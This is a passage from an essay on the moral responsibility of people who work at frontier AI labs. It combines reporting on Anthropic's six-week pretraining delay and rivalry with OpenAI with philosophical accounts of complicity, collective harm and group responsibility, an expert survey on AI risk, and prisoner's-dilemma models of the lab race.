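Amodei's example seems to have had some effect, since Altman matched his promise within hours or days. But OpenAI was also under other pressure. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company linked the programme to the accord it had signed at the White House, and California was suing it over dozens of incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

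### Giving up part of the lead

On 30 November Amodei announced a more demanding precaution, of the kind a careful leader is supposed to take. Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. If the company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is about half its lead. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from the teams that advance the frontier to alignment and related work.

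Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date, and that Anthropic will decide for itself when it is ready. The blog still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company's October filing to investors had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. Anthropic's products kept arriving on schedule, including two new models on 9 November. Its smaller experiments also continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

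Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day. If investors barely penalize a lab for being cautious, rivals have less reason to avoid caution. But the rise may mean that investors didn't expect the delay to slow Anthropic much.

OpenAI did not respond by delaying a model of its own either. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI had also published figures on its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Labs usually guard these figures because they show how quickly a company is improving. Zarkesh calls the disclosure an olive branch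 and thinks it could help the labs agree on how to slow down together.

In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, telling rivals how strong you are can make them take more risks, but the teams can't negotiate. Real labs can, though they need some way to measure progress before they can agree to limit it. Zarkesh accepts that perplexity is only a rough guide to danger and that OpenAI may prefer it because it suits the company. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, Zarkesh was dismayed that Amodei's essay gave the disclosure only one sentence.

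Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should leave the race and focus on advocacy or on safety research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would do so. A six-week delay is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of whether the company would give up the lead permanently.

### One lab or several?

Whether safety researchers should gather in one lab depends partly on how quickly their work there reaches diminishing returns. Suppose the first ten researchers at a lab lower its chance of causing a catastrophe by five percentage points, and the next ten lower it by two more. Twenty researchers at one lab would then lower its risk by seven points, while ten at each of two labs would lower each lab's risk by five points.

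If only the first lab to build a dangerous system can cause the catastrophe, putting all twenty people at one lab is better than spreading them out only if that lab has more than about a 71% chance of being first. Nobody can be that confident when the leaders are a few months apart. If any lab that builds such a system can cause a catastrophe, spreading them out is better even when everyone knows who will be first. The numbers are invented, but they show why Shlegeris's ten people in a careless company could do more good there than at Anthropic.

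The case for concentrating safety researchers in one lab is stronger if rival labs copy what those researchers produce. A training method that makes models more honest can help every lab once it is public, so it may be best to develop it wherever the colleagues and computing power are best. Other work is harder to copy because it has to be done inside each lab, such as checking a particular model before release or noticing that a manager has skipped a test.

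Spreading researchers across labs may also make the labs less hostile to each other. After resigning from Anthropic, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs and elsewhere, and found that he had been unfair to Altman. He urges his former colleagues to have such conversations while they still work there. Researchers with friends at several labs may find it easier to tell whether a rival is careless or only has a bad reputation at their own company.

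A capabilities researcher has a weaker case for choosing any lab on these grounds. If Anthropic is only slightly more careful than OpenAI, one more engineer there may add more to the race than to safety. If Anthropic is much more careful and uses its lead to slow down, the engineer may reduce the risk, and might be among the staff the company moves to alignment work. The delay and the evaluators' access are evidence of a difference between the two companies, but the weaker policy and METR's finding about speed make it hard to say the difference is large.

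## Can a person share responsibility for a harm they could not have prevented?

A researcher might conclude that joining a lab would change nothing, because someone equally able would otherwise do the same work. Many people would still say that anyone who helps build something dangerous shares the blame if it does harm. Moral philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly with examples involving weapons, torture and stolen food.

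### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the research will continue without George, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will probably push the research along faster.

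Williams pairs George with Jim, a visitor to a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot 20 villagers. The captain offers to free 19 of them if Jim shoots one himself, but the soldiers will shoot all 20 if he refuses.

Utilitarians judge acts by how much happiness they produce, so Williams expects them to say that George should take the job and Jim should shoot, and to find both answers obvious. He thinks neither answer is obvious. He suspects that Jim should probably shoot, but he thinks George should turn the job down.

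The utilitarian answers depend on negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If only outcomes matter, it is irrelevant whether George or the other man makes the weapons. Williams objects that this leaves out the other man's intentions. George's refusal gives the other man the opportunity to make the weapons, but doesn't make him do it.

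Williams thinks George's integrity is at stake. Opposing chemical weapons may be a commitment George has built his life around, but a utilitarian has to treat it as one preference among many, which George should drop whenever other people's plans mean that dropping it would produce a better overall outcome. George would then spend his working life making weapons because someone else was too eager to make them. The utilitarian can't answer this objection by pointing to the guilt George would feel, because if taking the job were right, the guilt would be irrational by utilitarian standards and should count for little.

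This argument applies only to people who have the commitment. A researcher who has never objected to building powerful AI doesn't betray any conviction by joining a lab, however dangerous the lab is. Williams explains why George may refuse the job, but he doesn't claim that George would be to blame for the weapons if he accepted it. He also admits that his examples exclude other options. George has almost no other job prospects, while a researcher with an offer from a lab usually has some.

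George may also have to deceive people. In the version in *George the Chemist* (Talanker, 2021), the older colleague advises him to keep his views quiet so that he gets the job. If George then wanted to hold the research back, he might have to sabotage it. AI labs don't always require this secrecy, since Carlsmith published his doubts about Anthropic when he joined it.

### A hundred bandits

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) begins with a scientist much like George. Glover points out that if "someone else will do it" excuses the scientist, it also excuses a hired killer or a gas-chamber attendant. But he is a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, so he can't dismiss the excuse just because it sounds bad.

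People often say that their contribution is too small to matter. Sometimes the contribution is large and only looks small next to the whole problem, as when someone saves one person from a famine. In other cases, the effect really is tiny. Someone who uses an electric heater during a power shortage may lengthen everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second.

Glover answers with a story about 100 hungry bandits who raid a village at lunchtime. Each steals one villager's plate of 100 beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, yet the bandits leave with the same 10,000 beans and the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm to each of 100 people, which adds up to the same harm as stealing one lunch. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

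He applies it only to harms that come in degrees. An election has a sharp threshold, so an extra vote for a candidate who is already winning by 1,000 doesn't change the result. AI work may include both kinds of contribution. If every lost day of preparation adds slightly to the risk, an engineer who brings the date forward resembles a bandit taking beans. If a project needs ten engineers and has twelve, one of them resembles the extra voter.

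Glover rejects the common reply "What if everybody did the same?" to the claim that an act makes no difference at all. Drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that a full description of the scientist's act includes the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise do it. If everybody in that position took the job, the result would be much the same as if one person did.

The software designer Matuschak (2023), in *Ethics of AI-based invention*, faced a similar problem when considering whether to build a reading tool using AI models. Someone had told him "you're just not that important". He tried replacing the question about his own project with a general rule, such as never inventing tools that displace jobs. But that would have ruled out the steam engine, and after he added enough exceptions, he could no longer tell whether a particular project broke the rule.

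Glover prefers to look for effects that the excuse leaves out. If the scientist refuses the job, he could do something useful elsewhere, whereas the runner-up might not have looked for useful work. Refusing on principle also makes weapons research slightly less respectable, while a disappointed applicant will only complain about the shortage of jobs. If the scientist takes the job and campaigns against such work, people will think him a hypocrite. If he takes it and works slowly on purpose, he has to lie every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

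Some of these effects reinforce themselves. A small party that loses votes looks less likely to win, so it loses more. Each public refusal to work at a lab could similarly make the next one easier. Matuschak accepts that he has little direct effect on AI, but says that young designers follow his example and start-ups copy his work, which draws more investment into the field. Most engineers have less influence than he does. Glover concedes that an unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job.

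He also considers whether it is unfair to leave others to do the work, and decides that it is unfair only if it makes their work harder, as when somebody stops helping to push a stalled car. Not voting passes this test because it burdens nobody. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, replies that unfairness may be bad even when it burdens nobody. If so, a researcher who takes a lab salary while relying on others' restraint could wrong the people who turned such salaries down.

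### The trouble with dividing a harm into shares

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) lists five mistakes in moral mathematics. The first is to give each member of a group a share of whatever the group does, which Glover's example of the bandits makes tempting.

He imagines 100 trapped miners and a lift that four people can raise by standing on a platform. Four rescuers are already on their way. A fifth person could join them or save ten other people alone. If five rescuers share the credit equally, each is credited with saving 20 lives, so joining looks twice as good as saving the ten. But four rescuers are enough to save all the miners, so if the fifth person joins them, the ten will die and no additional miners will be saved.

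Shares can also make a contribution look too small. Suppose only four people can reach the platform, and one of them could leave to save 50 people elsewhere. Leaving would save those 50, but the 100 miners would die. Counting shares makes leaving look better, because that person's share of the miners is only 25. Shapley values, a more sophisticated way to divide credit, can mislead people in similar ways. Parfit instead judges each choice by its counterfactual effect.

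Judging an act only by the difference it makes would excuse some murderers. Suppose X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither X nor Y could have saved him by not firing. Parfit therefore adds that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He limits the group to the smallest number of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which excludes passers-by.

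Parfit's Harmless Torturers case extends the idea to effects that nobody can feel. In the past, each of 1,000 torturers turned a switch 1,000 times on his own victim. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but every victim ended up in severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. Each victim still suffers 1,000 turns, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks the torturers still act wrongly, because they know that together they cause severe pain.

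Parfit's rule for sets of acts covers the thousands of people who work at AI labs at the same time, if what they are doing together is wrong. It fits the replaceable applicant less well, because Parfit didn't design it for people who are only waiting to act. X and Y both fired their guns, but George's rival makes no weapons if George takes the job. If every employee of a lab resigned and the lab filled their jobs again, the smallest group who could have prevented the harm would include applicants who had never worked there.

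### A small chance of making a big difference

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan tries to explain what is wrong with such acts without appealing to the group. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. One customer in 25 triggers an order, and the rest have no effect. A customer who doesn't know which sale is the trigger has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 chickens to die. The expected effect is one death, the same as if every customer caused one.

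The same calculation applies to a lab. Suppose it starts another risky project for every 50 researchers it gains, and each project does 50 units of harm. A recruit who doesn't know how close the lab is to its next project has a 1 in 50 chance of triggering it, so the expected harm of joining is 1/50 × 50, or one unit.

Kagan thinks there must be a trigger even among the Harmless Torturers. If someone asks a victim after each turn of the switch how he feels, his answers will start at "fine" and end at "agony", so some turn must change the answer, and each torturer risks making that turn. Julia Nefsky argues in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that the victim's answer can change without any change in what he feels. Similarly, somebody looking along a strip of paint that shades from red to orange will stop calling it red at some point, even though the patches on either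 side of that point look identical. If pain works like this, there may be no turn that makes it worse, and so no harm for Kagan to multiply by the chance of causing it.

Unlike pain, which comes in degrees, human extinction either happens or doesn't. If it happens with 6,000 researchers at work and wouldn't have happened with none, there must be some point in between where one more researcher makes the difference. Nefsky's objection matters more for gradual harms, such as a slow decline in the care labs take. In a later paper, *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she argues that an act can help to cause an outcome without changing it, provided that the outcome might have failed to occur partly because too few people acted that way. By that test, a researcher helps to build a dangerous model if, when they join, a shortage of researchers might still prevent it from being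 built.

Mark Budolfson accepts that triggers exist but doubts that ordinary people are likely to hit one. In *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism* (2019), he points out that supply chains contain slack. A shop that throws away unsold meat every week won't change its order just because one customer becomes a vegetarian. Labs may have slack too. Suppose the lab in the example keeps spare researchers so that resignations don't interrupt its projects, and one more recruit has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a new project. The expected harm then falls from one unit to 50/10,000, or 0.005 units.

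But slack can't make everyone's effect small. If 1,000 researchers lead to 20 projects, the effects of adding them one at a time must add up to 20 projects, so if most recruits make almost no difference, a few must make a large one. A recruit who expects to make almost no difference therefore needs evidence that the lab is far from the point where one more researcher would trigger another project, and outsiders rarely have that evidence.

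All these calculations also assume that turning down the job would leave the lab with less labour. If the lab is certain to hire an identical replacement, refusing can't stop a project from starting, so its expected effect is zero.

### Taking part

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that a person can be responsible for a harm whether or not their own actions made a difference to it. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, a raid so large that no single airman had much effect on the destruction. Kutz argues that each airman was still accountable for what they did together, because each intended to do his part in the raid.

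A participant doesn't have to care about the shared goal. An airman could have flown only to avoid punishment and still have meant to do his part. But Kutz doesn't think every participant deserves the same response. A victim may reasonably feel differently about the commander who planned a raid than about the mechanic who fuelled a plane.

Kutz's account fits a single lab much better than the AI industry. Anthropic's employees share a project, so they can be accountable for what Anthropic does. But Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to beat each other, and their employees don't intend to contribute to a joint act. Kutz treats harms such as pollution separately because drivers who pollute the air together have no common plan either. An employee at one lab may still share responsibility for the race, but that needs a different explanation.

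In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin distinguish partners, who plan and commit a wrong together, from accomplices, who knowingly help somebody else commit it. An accomplice's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly they helped, how much they contributed, and whether they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A contribution is worse if it is central to the wrong, close to it and hard to undo. Help can count even if it turned out to be unnecessary, as long as it might have been needed. Lepora and Goodin roughly multiply these factors, so somebody who couldn't have known what they were helping with isn't to blame, however useful their help was.

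Both accounts apply only if there is a wrong. No lab has caused human extinction, but exposing people to a serious risk can be wrong even if no one is hurt, as with a drunk driver who gets home safely. If a lab lowers the total risk, as Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does, it is much harder to say what its employees are complicit in.

### Three employees

Suppose a lab is doing wrong by building a dangerous model too quickly. It employs an accountant, a safety researcher, and a researcher who works on pretraining, the model's initial training.

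| | Pretraining researcher | Safety researcher | Accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes part in the project | Yes | Usually | Yes, in a minor role |
| Contribution to the wrong | Central and close | Indirect, through a more useful or trusted model | Necessary but distant |
| Knowledge of the danger | Usually high | High | Varies |
| Shares the lab's purpose | Often | Only in part | Perhaps not at all |

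The pretraining researcher is the most complicit on both Kutz's account and Lepora and Goodin's. The model wouldn't exist without this kind of work, and the researcher knows what the work is for. Being replaceable does little to reduce the researcher's complicity, because Kutz ignores replaceability and Lepora and Goodin count contributions that might have been necessary.

The accountant takes part too, since a lab can't pay its staff or raise money without accounts. Kutz would therefore hold them accountable to some extent, which some readers will see as a reason to reject his view. Lepora and Goodin would say that the accountant is much less to blame than the pretraining researcher, because the same work would serve any company and is many steps away from the model. The accountant may also know less, but one who helped to prepare Anthropic's share filing would have read its warning about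 existential risks and couldn't later claim to have been unaware of them.

The safety researcher is harder to judge. They probably understand the danger better than anyone else at the lab, and on Lepora and Goodin's account, knowledge increases blame. Their work may also help the lab release the model. But they want to make the model less dangerous, and if their tests lead the lab to delay or fix it, they have worked against the wrongdoing. If the lab ignores every test and uses their name to reassure the public, their good intentions count for much less, and they could be more complicit than the accountant.

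### "Better me than someone careless"

Lepora and Goodin argue that people can sometimes be right overall to contribute to a wrong, if they do enough good by it. Doctors faced this choice after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, when many of the killers fled to refugee camps in Zaire and took control of them. Doctors who treated the refugees there were also helping the killers. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that Lepora has worked for as a doctor, left the camps, while other sections stayed for a time.

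An AI researcher who uses this defence must be right about who would replace them and must do something that person wouldn't. The defence suits the safety researcher best, because a careless person would do that job badly. A pretraining researcher can use it only if they are more careful than the replacement in practice, for example by refusing to skip a test. If they write the same code the replacement would have written, their worries don't make the model any safer. The accountant, who has less to excuse, can hardly use it at all.

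Ben and Lawrence debated how often such a defence is sincere and correct. Lawrence, arguing his assigned side, was sure that many people had joined the Nazis thinking "better me in charge than a real Nazi", and said that most people who believe they are in this position are wrong. Ben doubted the historical claim. He guessed that most Nazi staff had deceived themselves or avoided thinking about it, and that the excuse is more common in AI, where a community of people who think of themselves as good has joined the industry. Neither offered figures. If Ben is right, AI researchers have more reason than most people to distrust the defence when they make it.

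The defence can also be true of each person individually without being true of the group. Suppose 60 careful people and 60 careless people apply for 100 posts at a lab. Any one careful applicant can truthfully say that the lab would fill the post without them, because 119 applicants would remain. But if all 60 careful applicants refused, the lab could fill only 60 posts, and 40 would stay empty. One careful applicant's replacement might also be another careful applicant making the same excuse.

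Ben acknowledged this problem while defending the right to join. He said that if half of all Nazis had privately opposed genocide but stayed because it was better to have opponents on the inside, they would obviously have made the wrong decision. He thought only a handful of very influential people should do this, and that opponents of an organisation should avoid supplying as much as 5% of its resources. The exact figure is arbitrary, but some such limit seems necessary, and a researcher can't tell whether it has been reached by looking only at their own job.

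### Doing it yourself

Common sense objects to doing harmful work even if somebody else would do it anyway. 80,000 Hours shares this objection, but consequentialists have difficulty explaining it. Glover quotes Solzhenitsyn, who said that a brave person can let lies come into the world, or even rule it, but not through him. Glover objects that other people may suffer so that this person can avoid taking part in a wrong. He also thinks the principle relies on a doubtful distinction between doing harm and allowing it, and that people can reasonably overrule their moral feelings. For example, somebody disgusted by experiments on animals may decide, after thinking about medicine, that the reaction was exaggerated.

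There are practical reasons to keep the rule anyway. People know more about what they will do than about what a stranger would have done in their place, and they are tempted to believe whatever lets them take a well-paid job. Lawrence argued that the world would be better if people didn't do things they thought were bad. He admitted this was hard to justify by adding up the results of each act, but thought it a sensible rule to live by.

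Williams didn't treat the objection as absolute, since he thought Jim should probably shoot. The objection is easier to outweigh in a capabilities researcher's case, because writing training code is a far less direct way of harming someone than shooting them. But the researcher also has a weaker justification than Jim, who knows that he will save 19 people and is being begged by the villagers to accept. The researcher has much weaker evidence of doing good, and most of the people who would bear the risk haven't been asked.

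### Are lab staff like tobacco workers?

Some critics say AI lab employees behave worse than tobacco company employees. Tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, and an AI system that escaped human control could kill all 8 billion. These critics think the public judges tobacco workers more harshly only because campaigners spent decades stigmatizing the industry. They add that AI researchers can't claim ignorance, since most have heard the arguments about extinction and their own chief executives have repeated them.

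Defenders of lab staff can accept that a typical lab job does more expected harm than a job at a tobacco company, but they argue that character depends on what people believe about their work as well as its effects. By this reasoning, someone who takes a typical lab job while sharing the critics' view of the danger shows worse character than a tobacco worker, but most staff don't share that view. Similarly, someone who promoted communism in the late 19th century wasn't unusually wicked, whatever communist governments did later. Defenders may still fault researchers for not thinking hard enough about the risk, though they think most people in their place would do the same.

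The critics answer that most people don't hold such powerful positions, and that a person who seeks one out has a greater duty to find out what the work might do than someone who never had the chance.

The death tolls are a poor basis for the comparison. Tobacco deaths are certain, while the 8 billion deaths from AI are only possible, and people weigh that possibility very differently. AI may also cure diseases, whereas cigarettes offer little benefit. Tobacco workers have the better case on consent, because most of the people tobacco kills chose to smoke, even if addiction made it hard to stop, and hardly anybody has agreed to a risk of extinction.

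Much of the disagreement comes from confusing judgements of acts with judgements of people, which Glover kept separate. He thought Jim would be wrong to refuse, but that we might still admire him if he couldn't bring himself to shoot. We would admire him less if he explained that he had read an article by Bernard Williams and was preserving his integrity, even though 19 more people would die. Similarly, a critic can think that pretraining work is among the most harmful jobs in the world without thinking that the people who do it are wicked. Showing that they are decent and sincere doesn't show that they should keep doing it.

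## What do researchers owe as a group?

A researcher who bears little individual blame may still belong to a group that bears a lot. The group could be the company that builds a dangerous model, its employees, or all AI researchers. Philosophers treat these cases differently because a company has ways of making decisions as a group, which the world's AI researchers lack.

### The company

The philosopher Peter French argued that a company can act on its own intentions. It has an internal decision structure, which consists of an organizational chart and rules that determine which decisions count as the company's. A lab has released a model if its executives approved the release under those rules, but not if an engineer leaked it.

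List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, defends a similar view that he developed with Philip Pettit. He holds that anything, human or not, is fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions:

1. It can judge its choices right or wrong, and act on those judgements.
2. It has the information it needs to judge them, or could reasonably get it.
3. It has real control over what it chooses.

Frontier labs seem to meet all three. A lab's release rules are a procedure for judging whether an action is acceptable, and its staff know more about its models than any outsider. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model suggests that a lab can choose to slow down despite competition, even if doing so is expensive.

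List also points out that a group can reach a decision that none of its members supports. His example is a court, but the same thing could happen at a lab. Suppose three reviewers are deciding whether to release a model. The lab's rules require the model to have no dangerous abilities, to be secure against theft and to follow instructions reliably. Each reviewer thinks the model fails a different one of these tests and passes the other two. If they vote on each test separately, the model passes all three by two votes to one, and the lab releases a model that every reviewer would have held back. Each reviewer voted honestly, so the people who designed the procedure may be more to blame than the reviewers.

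### Many hands

In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found that the operating company was careless at every level. Yet, as List recounts, nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the harm.

This is an example of the problem of many hands, which Thompson (1980) described in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. When many officials contribute to a government decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. Thompson thought people distort the idea of responsibility when they assign it by rank or to the organisation as a whole. He preferred to ask what each official had caused and whether they had acted willingly.

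Lab employees can excuse themselves by denying that they caused much ("Someone else would have done it") or that they acted willingly ("I didn't know" or "I had no choice").

Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that can both look like the problem of many hands. In a responsibility void, nobody is responsible for the outcome. When responsibility is fragmented, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. If thieves stole a model and used it in an attack, one employee might be responsible for the model's abilities, another for the weak security, and an executive for ignoring a warning, even though nobody was responsible for the whole attack.

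An employee's share of the responsibility could depend on their authority, what they knew and how easily they could leave. List thinks individuals can be responsible for what a group does if they knowingly and willingly carried out its decisions, authorised them or designed the organisation. This covers managers, directors and founders, and potentially shareholders and regulators.

A director can have authority over a decision without casting the deciding vote. If a board of nine directors approves a dangerous release by seven votes to two, no single director's vote changed the result. Under a test List describes, a vote still matters if it is a necessary part of some set of votes that would have been enough. All seven votes pass this test, because five were enough to approve the release and each of the seven belongs to some set of exactly five.

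A safety researcher may know more than the chief executive about a model's flaws but have no power to stop its release. If the researcher warns the executive, who releases the model anyway, the executive is more to blame. A researcher who gave no warning would be more to blame than either of them. Researchers also differ in how free they are to leave. An engineer whose visa depends on the job is less free than one with savings and another offer. Someone who would lose unvested shares worth millions by leaving still has a choice.

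### Can strangers be to blame for not organising?

AI researchers as a whole have no board and take no votes. In a 1970 paper, the philosopher Virginia Held argued that even an unorganised collection of people can be morally responsible for failing to act. *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid, 2016) gives a version of her main example, in which a few strangers on an underground train watch a bully beat somebody up and do nothing. A passenger who intervened alone would probably get hurt, but two together could stop the attack.

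Held would consider the passengers responsible for failing to act as a group, and each of them responsible to some degree, but only if they understand what is happening, the right action is obvious to a reasonable person, and that action is clearly likely to turn out well. If the right action isn't obvious, they aren't to blame for failing to take it, but they may still be to blame for failing to form a group that could decide what to do.

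Many AI researchers meet the condition about understanding, since they have heard the arguments about extinction, but as a group they don't meet the others. Well-informed people disagree about whether researchers should all stop work, help the most careful lab or carry on as they are, whereas everyone in the carriage can see that somebody should stop the bully. On Held's conditions, researchers aren't collectively to blame for failing to halt AI development, but they could be to blame for never having formed a body that could decide what to do.

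AI researchers would find it much harder to form one than the passengers would, because they number in the thousands, live in different countries and often work for rivals under confidentiality agreements. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, cites Stanley Bates's objection that the groups in Held's thought experiments could all discuss what to do and had at least an informal way of deciding. AI researchers can at least talk at conferences and online, so they are somewhere between Held's groups and people who never meet.

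Schmid has a different objection. Suppose one passenger asks the others for help, and they all look away. The group has still failed to act, but Schmid thinks the passenger who asked isn't even slightly to blame. If so, researchers owe a serious attempt to organise their colleagues, and those who have made one aren't at fault if their colleagues ignored them.

It is also unclear who belongs to the group. Petersson imagines someone who dies trapped under a girder that any two people could have lifted. If all that matters is what would have saved the victim, every pair who didn't lift it is equally involved in the death. He would blame only those who could have helped and knowingly chose not to. He also thinks a group can act, or fail to act, only if its members see themselves as part of something that could act together. "AI researchers" is too broad a group by this standard, because it includes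 people who write software to find tumours and don't work on frontier models. Safety researchers at the main labs, many of whom know one another and have changed employers, are a better candidate.

### The individualist reply

Individualists believe that only people can be blamed, and that talk of a group's beliefs or guilt is shorthand for statements about its members. Anthony Quinton, whom List quotes, held that saying the working class is determined to resist a law just means that all or most workers are determined to resist it. On this view, once an inquiry has assigned every employee of the ferry company the blame they deserve, no blame is left for the company.

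List admits that his opponents could be right about the ferry. Even if individuals seem to deserve too little blame, that doesn't prove the company deserves the rest, because sometimes there may be less blame than people want. His main argument is that social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, which is a reason to think they are agents. This is better evidence that companies are agents than that they are guilty, because by List's definition even a thermostat can count as a very simple agent. The case for guilt depends on his further claim that a company can make moral judgements.

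A researcher can often ignore this dispute. An individualist can agree that each passenger should have tried to recruit another. A government can fine a lab to prevent future harm without deciding whether a company can be guilty. And List thinks a company and its employees can both be responsible at once, so on his view employees can't shift their own share of the blame to the company.

### What 272 experts thought

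In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries who was responsible for dealing with 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. 214 people completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

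The experts rated seven types of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI, which include the frontier labs, had a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored 4 or 5 for most risks. Members of the public and others affected by AI usually scored 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable.

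Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how to divide a developer's responsibility among its employees, and their categories include workers only as people affected by AI's decisions. So a rating of 5 for developers doesn't mean that an engineer at a lab is primarily responsible for the risk. The rating also combines who should address a risk, who can, and who helps cause it, and an engineer might score differently on each.

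The panel wasn't a random sample. Some experts nominated themselves, 79% came from Europe or North America, and each rated only the risks they knew about. Saeri and colleagues think the disagreements about responsibility were mostly about values, so more data wouldn't settle them. The ratings are useful evidence of what specialists expect of labs and governments, but not proof that the specialists are right.

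The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competition between developers would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, over five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate fell to about 7%. Saeri and colleagues describe the obstacle as a collective-action problem, because everybody benefits when a developer slows down but only that developer bears the burden.

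### The dilemma for labs and recruits

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both refuse than if both cooperate. Suppose two labs can each slow down or race. The table uses invented scores to show how good each outcome is for each lab, counting both profit and safety, with Lab A's score first.

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
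|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows down** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **Lab A races** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If Lab B slows down, Lab A gets 8 by racing and 6 by slowing down. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 3 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Lab A therefore races in either case. Lab B reasons the same way, so both race and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each by slowing down.

The labs might not be in this position. A lab that expected the race to end badly even if it won might score winning alone at 4 instead of 8. It would then prefer to slow down as long as its rival did too, and a promise it could trust from its rival might be enough to get it to do so. With the scores in the table, each lab would break such a promise unless somebody could punish it for doing so.

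Recruits can face the same problem. Suppose labs offer jobs to 100 people. Each person who accepts gains 3 points from the job, but the added risk takes 0.05 points from each of the 100 people, including the one who accepts. Whatever the others do, each recruit is 2.95 points better off accepting. But if all 100 accept, each gains 3 points and loses 5, which leaves everyone 2 points worse off than if all had refused.

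Accepting the job loses the group 5 points and gains it only 3, so a recruit who cared about the other 99 as much as themselves would refuse, unless someone else would take the job anyway.

### Choosing as if for everyone

One response is universalisation, testing a principle by imagining that everybody acted on it. Immanuel Kant's example is a man who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, so the trick would stop working. Taking a lab job doesn't defeat itself in this way. A recruit might still be making an unfair exception of themselves if they would not want everyone else to build dangerous systems on the excuse that rivals will do so anyway. But the principle could instead be "take the job if an equally able person otherwise would", and, as Glover argued about weapons scientists, the result would be much the same however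 many people followed it.

Rule consequentialists say that people should follow the rules that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted them. One such rule might be that nobody should speed up AI until somebody knows how to make it safe. But a rule that works well when everyone follows it can work badly when only a few do, as when one country disarms and its enemies don't. Brad Hooker, who defends the theory, includes a rule that people must prevent disasters, even if they have to break other rules to do it. His rule doesn't settle much here, since people who join labs and people who refuse to can both say that they are preventing a disaster.

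Carlsmith draws a similar distinction. He thinks a wiser world wouldn't let any company build superintelligence yet, but he doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down by itself.

Donald Regan developed a theory called co-operative utilitarianism to deal with cases like these. In his best-known example, two people each have a button. The result is worth 10 units if both press, 6 if neither does, and nothing if only one does. If neither presses, each has done the best they could given what the other did, but together they have missed the best result. Regan's solution is for people to find out who else is willing to cooperate, work out the best thing they can do together given how everyone else will behave, and then each do their part.

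The argument from correlated choices doesn't require anyone to find partners. If you played the labs' game against an exact copy of yourself, the copy would do whatever you did, so you would get 6 points if you slowed down and 3 if you raced. Some decision theorists conclude that you should slow down. Others reply that your choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, and that racing gets you 2 more points whatever the copy has decided.

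Real labs are only partly alike. If a lab thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival will make the same choice, then by the first group's reasoning:

- slowing down is worth 6*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 5*q*
- racing is worth 3*q* + 8(1 − *q*), or 8 − 5*q*

Slowing down is better if *q* is above 0.7. That is a lot to expect of rivals with different leaders and investors.

Carlsmith takes this kind of reasoning seriously, but he doesn't think it shows that Anthropic should leave the race. Some developers' stated beliefs and intentions suggest that they would carry on whatever anybody else did. They aren't reasoning like a developer that is looking for a policy everyone could adopt, so that developer can't take its own restraint as evidence that they will hold back too. Carlsmith notes that some decision theories might imply that Anthropic should act as those developers would if they had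 better values, but he finds this less natural.

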